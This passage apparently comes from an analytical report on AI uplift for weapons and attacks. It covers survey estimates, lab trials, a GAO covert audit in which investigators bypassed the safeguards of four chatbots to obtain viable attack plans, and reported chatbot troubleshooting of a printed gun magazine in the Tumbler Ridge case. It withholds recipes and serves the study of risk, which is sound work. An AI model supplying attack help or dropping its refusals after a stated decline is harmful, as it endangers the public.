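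Other answers in the survey also cast doubt on the 1.5%. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza. That would be far more alarming than a test score, so one would expect it to get the higher estimate. When Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters a similar question after o3 had passed the test, the median was again 0.3%. The two surveys had different participants and slightly different questions, so their results don't necessarily conflict, but it would be unwise to treat the fivefold increase as a measurement.

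The survey is more persuasive on what would reduce the risk. In the scenario where half of non-experts could make influenza, the median estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if developers strengthened their safeguards and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Screening controls access to materials, so it could stop even someone with excellent instructions.

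### Whether novices are the right people to study

Some critics think the Active Site trial tested the wrong people. Experts know what to ask and can spot a bad answer, so they should be able to get dangerous help from a model before novices can. If developers wait for a trial to find uplift among novices, experts may already have had it for years. The people behind past biological attacks also tended to have some training, as those in Aum did.

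One reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose that one person in a million would want to use such a weapon. A country of 300 million people would have 300 of them, while its 200,000 biology PhDs would include, on average, 0.2. An expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed for the two groups to pose an equal threat. That could be true for a task this hard, and the calculation assumes that experts and novices are equally likely to want to do it. But it shows why a small chance of success among novices can't be ignored.

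The critics are right that a null result for novices shouldn't reassure anyone about experts. Hong and colleagues themselves suggest that novices may fail to recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, which would leave part of a model's ability unused. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* adds that experts could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. A professional virologist needs little help and a film student needs too much, so a more worrying user may be someone with a chemistry degree who lacks one skill.

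There is little laboratory evidence on how much models help experts. In the Active Site trial, prior experience in biology made no detectable difference to how much the models helped with cell culture, but the team had excluded anyone with much experience, so the range was narrow. Experts also differ so much from one another that two randomly chosen groups may not be comparable unless they are large. A crossover trial would avoid this problem by comparing each expert's results on two similar tasks, one done with the internet alone and the other with the internet and a model. Half the experts would use the model first, and half would use it second. METR's Righetti wants researchers to start piloting studies of experts now, and expects these studies to be considerably harder to run.

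The objection mostly fails as a criticism of this trial, at least for the scenario of a non-expert with a weapon recipe, because that scenario concerns novices and the trial tested them. The objection is stronger against any developer that treats uplift among novices as the only warning sign worth monitoring.

### From cell culture to assembly

These trials tested biology tasks, whereas the scenario began with assembly instructions. Even within biology, the models seem to have helped with cell culture but not with completing DNA assembly, though the same people did both in the same building. Applying an average of these results to workshop tasks would be a guess. Romero-Severson and colleagues warn that a trial's task and equipment have to resemble those in the threat under study before anyone generalises from it.

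A model could be more useful in mechanical work than in laboratory work for several reasons. A beginner can photograph a loose joint and ask about it, but he may not notice for a day that his cells are dying, and by then he may have nothing informative to photograph. Mechanical faults also tend to remain unchanged while someone looks for them, and a badly drilled panel takes less time to replace than a failed culture.

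But the same features also help people who don't use a model. Assembly manuals and repair videos are plentiful, so the internet alone would be a strong baseline. Both of Active Site's groups preferred video for work with cells, and there seems to be no reason to expect a weaker preference for mechanical assembly.

The red-button error would probably carry over, since a model that misdescribes a laboratory instrument could also misdescribe an unfamiliar drill press, and that mistake could injure the user. Otherwise, it is hard to predict whether a model would help novices more or less with mechanical work than with laboratory work. Nobody seems to have published a comparable randomised trial in which novices build a mechanical device with and without a model, although a trial using a harmless device would cost much less than eight weeks in a biology laboratory.

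## Audits and documented cases outside the laboratory

No trial has had novices build a device, so the nearest evidence comes from a government audit of public chatbots and a few criminal cases. This evidence has an advantage over several of the trials because people used the same products as ordinary customers, with the safeguards on. But there was no comparison group, so it is much easier to establish that someone got help from a chatbot than that the help made a difference.

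### The GAO's covert test

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for the US Congress and doesn't usually test commercial products, but Senator Maggie Hassan asked it to find out how people could misuse AI tools sold to the public. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), GAO investigators ran the tests in spring 2026 without the developers' knowledge. The GAO released the results on 18 November 2026 in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*.

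The investigators chose four widely used American platforms and randomly assigned two to each of two scenarios. In one, the attacker wanted to kill or injure many people with a bomb, and in the other to damage the economy by attacking the power grid. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the versions tested as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. The safeguards on all four platforms provided some resistance, but the investigators bypassed them and obtained usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours. The GAO withheld the prompts and did not disclose which platform produced which plan.

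The GAO then checked the plans through research, site visits and conversations with experts, and called them "largely viable". In Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, the GAO's Kevin Walsh describes showing an explosive recipe to a bomb squad commander, who confirmed that the device would detonate. This is a better check than an AI grader with a marking scheme because the commander knows such devices from practice, but the commander was still judging a text. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that the GAO modified some checks for safety and did not test every instruction. The GAO assessed whether the information could help someone plan an attack, and did not claim that an attack would succeed.

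The checks also turned up errors. One plan gave the wrong date for an event, another put roads in the wrong places, and a chatbot overlooked a set of high walls.

Walsh told Cybernews that the grid plans had some minor problems but that the two explosives plans were "free of hallucinations". That seems to conflict with the wrong date, because CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) describes an exact date as part of an explosives plan. Perhaps Walsh meant only the device. If so, the chatbots were right about the part that a layman can't check and wrong about details that anyone could correct with a calendar or a visit, which is more worrying than the reverse.

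The GAO wrote that the details "were not novel" and that many of the specifics are on the internet, although it added that the platforms could raise ideas that basic research would not readily turn up. Recall or web search could therefore account for most of what the investigators got. The audit is fairly strong evidence about whether the information was correct, at least for the explosive device, but it provides no evidence about whether someone could carry out a plan, because nobody did.

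### What the companies objected to

Anthropic complained that the GAO had no baseline and so could not measure uplift. The GAO accepted that a test with a control group would have value, but replied that its task had not included finding out how much faster AI made the planning.

The GAO report states that plans that could have taken weeks or months took hours with AI. Since no second team worked without a chatbot, the "weeks or months" can only be an estimate. In Amazon's trial, participants with only a search engine wrote complete plans in the six hours allowed, though their plans may not have been as good as the GAO's. AI could plausibly save time, which could matter to someone who would otherwise lose interest, but the audit didn't measure this. It could easily have included a second team with the same scenario, the same 12 hours and a search engine, and had the same bomb squad commander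 read both teams' plans.

OpenAI argued that the GAO report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators, outside research or the GAO's own analysis. MeriTalk confirms that the investigators combined the platforms' answers with outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans. The GAO responded by pointing to its methodology and repeating that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information usable in an attack.

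That answer shows that the safeguards failed, but not that a non-expert would have ended up with the same plan. Suppose a cabinetmaker asks a chatbot for a design, notices that the door won't clear the frame, and moves the hinge without much thought. The finished drawing will look like the chatbot's work, but a beginner with the same answers would have built a cabinet that doesn't open. Experienced investigators may have made similar repairs to the attack plans, and readers would have trouble finding them.

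The GAO accepted Anthropic's further point that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that nobody should compare the platforms with one another. How little four trials can establish is easy to calculate. Let $p$ be the chance that a team like the GAO's gets a usable plan from a popular platform within 12 hours, and assume that $p$ is the same for all four. The chance of four successes in a row is $p^4$, and

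$$p^4 = 0.05 \quad \text{gives} \quad p \approx 0.47$$

Even if such teams failed slightly more often than they succeeded, one audit in twenty would still end with four successes out of four. The result makes a very low success rate unlikely, but the true rate could be 60% or close to 100%.

But the objection does not weaken the GAO's central finding that someone can bypass the safeguards on a commercial chatbot, because one example is enough to show this and the GAO had four. According to CBS News, Anthropic did not deny that persistent testers can extract harmful answers by lying about why they want them, although it said that it could not verify the GAO's findings.

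All four companies said their products had improved since the tests. OpenAI went furthest by replaying the requests behind 325 responses on GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or offered safer alternatives. FedScoop adds that Astra refused the requests behind three responses that OpenAI said had fallen short of its policies. Nobody outside the company has verified the retest. The retest is also easy to pass because it repeats requests written for an older model, while a person who was refused would try something else.

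If the three responses were among the 325, OpenAI's safeguards failed less than 1% of the time by its own count. Walsh described a similar conversation with one of the companies, which he did not name. Its representatives pointed out that about a third of the requests had been refused, another third had received harmless answers, and others had been redirected towards something safer. Such figures are reasonable for measuring how the product treats requests, but they are a poor measure of how well it protects the public, because safeguards that stop 99% of 300 harmful requests still let three through. Three answers may be enough for someone who already knows what information he is missing.

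Some protections worked only after the fact. One company suspended an investigator's account after testing had ended. According to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, both platforms in the grid scenario removed some of the information they had given, but only after the auditors had read it. The auditors could not tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors.

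### A printed magazine in Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar shot her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then killed five children and an educational assistant at the local secondary school and shot herself. In November, Mother Jones published excerpts from her conversations with ChatGPT about firearms. This seems to be the closest documented case to this report's scenario, because a teenager with no known professional training was making part of a weapon and asked a chatbot what was wrong with it.

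Mother Jones reports that in September 2025 a woman uploaded to ChatGPT a photograph of an ammunition magazine she had 3D-printed. ChatGPT complimented her on the quality of the print. About six weeks later she described a fault that appeared when she loaded the magazine. ChatGPT named a likely cause, asked for more information and offered to work out a replacement for the failing component. In December she asked about a 3D-printed rifle foregrip. ChatGPT declined to help with building firearms, citing safety, but then answered the question.

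OpenAI did not respond to the publication's questions. It had closed Van Rootselaar's first account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence and decided not to alert the authorities. In an open letter to the Canadian government, it acknowledged that she had a second account, which it said it discovered only after police had identified her. OpenAI has therefore confirmed that both accounts existed, but the evidence for the exchanges about the magazine comes from material that one reporter reviewed and from his unnamed sources.

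It is less certain whether she used the part. The best public evidence is an FBI complaint against an alleged accomplice, James Bryant of Bellingham, Washington. Global News' *FBI depicts Tumbler Ridge shooter's guns, including 'SKS' once confiscated by RCMP* (2026) reports that she told Bryant in online messages about a printed foregrip, firearm magazines and another device for her rifle. Bryant allegedly told the FBI that she "ended up using some of these same items" in the attack. The quoted statement doesn't identify the items, and it is unclear from the list whether the magazines were printed.

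| Statement | Basis | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Van Rootselaar killed eight people | Accounts from police and prosecutors | Confirmed |
| ChatGPT discussed a fault in a magazine she had printed | Chat history reviewed by Mother Jones | Reported by one outlet, with no reply from OpenAI |
| She told Bryant about a printed foregrip, magazines and another device | Messages described in the FBI complaint | Alleged |
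| She used some of those items in the attack | What Bryant allegedly told the FBI | Alleged, without saying which items |
| She repaired the faulty magazine and used it | None of the above | Not publicly confirmed |

Canadian authorities have said she used a long gun and a modified rifle. They have released few further details, and their criminal investigation is still open.

In the exchanges that Mother Jones published, the magazine already existed when it was first shown to ChatGPT, so the case provides no evidence that a model can design a weapon. It concerns execution, particularly the troubleshooting help that Brent and McKelvey consider very important. But an offer to work out a replacement is useful only if the person accepts it, the calculation is right and the repair works.

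According to the complaint, Bryant told officers that Van Rootselaar had stolen firearms and ammunition from her family's safe. Police had once confiscated one of the weapons she intended to use and later returned it. She got the guns without a printer or a chatbot and could have carried out a shooting without any printed part, although a working magazine might have made it worse.

Any account of what she could have found without ChatGPT is largely guesswork. Hobbyists have discussed printed gun parts online for years, and many could probably have diagnosed the same fault, but a hobbyist might have wondered why a teenager wanted to know. Violence prevention experts told Mother Jones that chatbots are far more efficient than internet searches for gathering tactical information, and that their human-like manner can fuel violent thinking in troubled people. The written tests and laboratory trials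 do not measure this second effect, though a chatbot could make an attack more likely by encouraging someone who might otherwise have given up, even if it taught them nothing new.

She also allegedly had a human adviser, James Bryant. CityNews' *New details in extensive FBI account of Tumbler Ridge, B.C., mass shooting* (2026) reports the FBI's claim that the two talked daily in the six months before the attack, and that Bryant gave tactical advice and helped her test livestream equipment. FOX 13 Seattle's *WA man arrested for assisting in deadly B.C., Canada school shooting* (2026) quotes the acting US attorney's allegation that he also provided technical advice and money. The Canadian Press' *U.S. grand jury indicts alleged Tumbler Ridge conspirator James Bryant* (2026) reports that a grand jury indicted him on 14 October for conspiracy to murder people in a foreign country. Bryant has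 pleaded not guilty, and no court has tested the claims.

If the allegations are true, it is even harder to say what the chatbot contributed, because Van Rootselaar could have taken many of the same questions to Bryant. According to the complaint, she did not know how to drive, and Bryant, who lived hundreds of miles away, helped her start the car that she drove to the school. This bears on the argument about tacit knowledge, because it would be a case of remote help getting a beginner through an unfamiliar physical step, and a chatbot can also help remotely. But starting a car is simple, and the example does not show that someone could learn cell culture the same way.

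The attack involved one other home-made weapon, an explosive device. The FBI says that she lit it and threw it inside the school, where it ignited and left blast marks. The deaths came from gunfire. Mother Jones reports that she had discussed homemade explosives with ChatGPT, but the complaint doesn't mention ChatGPT, so it doesn't connect those conversations with the device. The reported conversations alone don't show that ChatGPT supplied the recipe.

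More details may come out in court, because British Columbia has sued OpenAI over its role in the case. CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026) reports that the province's departing attorney general, Niki Sharma, has asked the incoming government to confirm that it will continue the suit. Excerpts alone can't show whether the shooter followed the advice or whether the part worked, but the full chat history, read alongside a forensic examination of the weapons, could.

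### The soldier in Las Vegas

On 1 January 2025, a vehicle exploded outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. The driver, Matthew Livelsberger, had shot himself just before the explosion, and seven other people had minor injuries. A few days later, police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives while preparing the attack. The sheriff said it was the first case he knew of in the United States in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build such a device.

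Livelsberger was a serving US Army special forces soldier, so he is a poor example of a non-expert. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given him information already available on the internet and had warned him against harmful or illegal activity. The company has an interest in giving that account, but it is plausible, and someone with his background may have needed little help from ChatGPT or the internet.

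The damage was small compared with what such an attack could have done, but that is evidence against the chatbot's advice only if somebody knows that the attacker followed it. He may have ignored the advice, followed good advice badly, or intended a smaller attack than people assumed.

Questions alone are even weaker evidence. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported on biological-weapon questions put to ChatGPT. Such questions can reveal interest and sometimes intent, so a company has good reason to look into them, but a student, a novelist and a would-be attacker might all type the same one. An expert would have to examine the answers to assess their correctness, and someone would have to find out what the person did next to learn anything about execution.

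### Why the cases don't add up to a rate

Mother Jones alone has documented multiple attacks since February 2026 in which the attacker allegedly planned with a chatbot. It has also analysed a year's worth of chat logs from the suspect in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A count of such cases is useful, but nobody can use it to calculate how likely a person who asks a chatbot for a weapon is to get a working one.

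The main difficulty is that successes and failures don't have the same chance of becoming public. A case usually comes to light because someone carried out an attack, or because police made an arrest. If a person gets a wrong answer, spends a weekend on it and gives up, there is normally nothing to report. Let $s$ be the true share of attempts that succeed, $d_s$ the chance that a success becomes public, and $d_f$ the chance that a failure does. The share of successes among published cases is then

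$$\frac{s\,d_s}{s\,d_s + (1-s)\,d_f}$$

Suppose, hypothetically, that 1% of 1,000 attempts succeed, giving 10 successes and 990 failures. If newspapers report 90% of the successes but only 1% of the failures, readers will see nine successes and about ten failures. They would conclude that nearly half of all attempts succeed, although only 1% do.

Documented cases can also understate AI's role in attacks. An attacker who used an open-weight model on his own computer may leave no record with any company, and investigators could miss that he used it. OpenAI disclosed nothing publicly about the contents of Van Rootselaar's second account, and outsiders learned of them only because a reporter gained access to some of the material. Developers could count the requests, refusals and answers in their own logs, but they would still have to find out what users did afterward.

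Even an accurate count of attackers who had used chatbots would be weak evidence that chatbots helped them. If half of all 18-year-olds regularly use a chatbot, about half of the attackers of that age will have used one too, even if chatbots have no effect on violence. As chatbots become more common, nearly every attacker will have one on their phone. To show uplift, researchers would need to know how often similar people succeed without chatbots, which they can learn from a trial but not from a criminal case.

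A single case can still disprove a general claim. The GAO's test disproves the claim that the safeguards on popular chatbots can't be bypassed. If Mother Jones's excerpts are accurate, the Tumbler Ridge case also disproves the claims that nobody planning an attack would ask a chatbot about a weapon part and that a chatbot would always refuse to discuss one.

### Fluent recipes and correct ones

Walsh took the explosive recipe to a bomb squad commander because reading it was not enough to tell whether it was sound. Most people who come across an alarming transcript have no such expert to consult. They can see numbered steps, a confident tone and technical terms that look right, but a language model writes that way whether or not the content is correct.

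Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim after new evidence, shows how little those impressions are worth. Suppose, again with invented figures, that half of the recipes a chatbot gives for some difficult task are correct. Nearly all of its answers read well, including 99% of the correct ones and 95% of the wrong ones. For a reader who can judge only the style, the chance that a convincing recipe is correct is

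$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.5}{0.99 \times 0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.5} \approx 51\%$$

which is barely better than the 50% he started with. An expert who accepts 95% of the correct recipes and only 10% of the wrong ones would end up at about 90% after accepting one. Both have read the same page.

Without training, a journalist or politician who wants to warn about a recipe can't tell whether it would work, and neither can the person who wants to use it. Someone who posts a chatbot's "bomb instructions" online may be spreading something dangerous or something that would never work, without knowing which. The GAO's decision to withhold the recipes was sensible, but it means that outsiders have to trust the experts' verdict.

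A non-expert can get round this problem when a failure is visible and harmless, as with the wobbling cabinet. Van Rootselaar could discover that her magazine was faulty by filling it and seeing it fail, without understanding how it worked. She could test a repair the same way, with or without a chatbot's help. Someone who uses a wrong recipe for an explosive may not get a second attempt, and asking the chatbot beforehand whether its recipe is right only produces another fluent answer.
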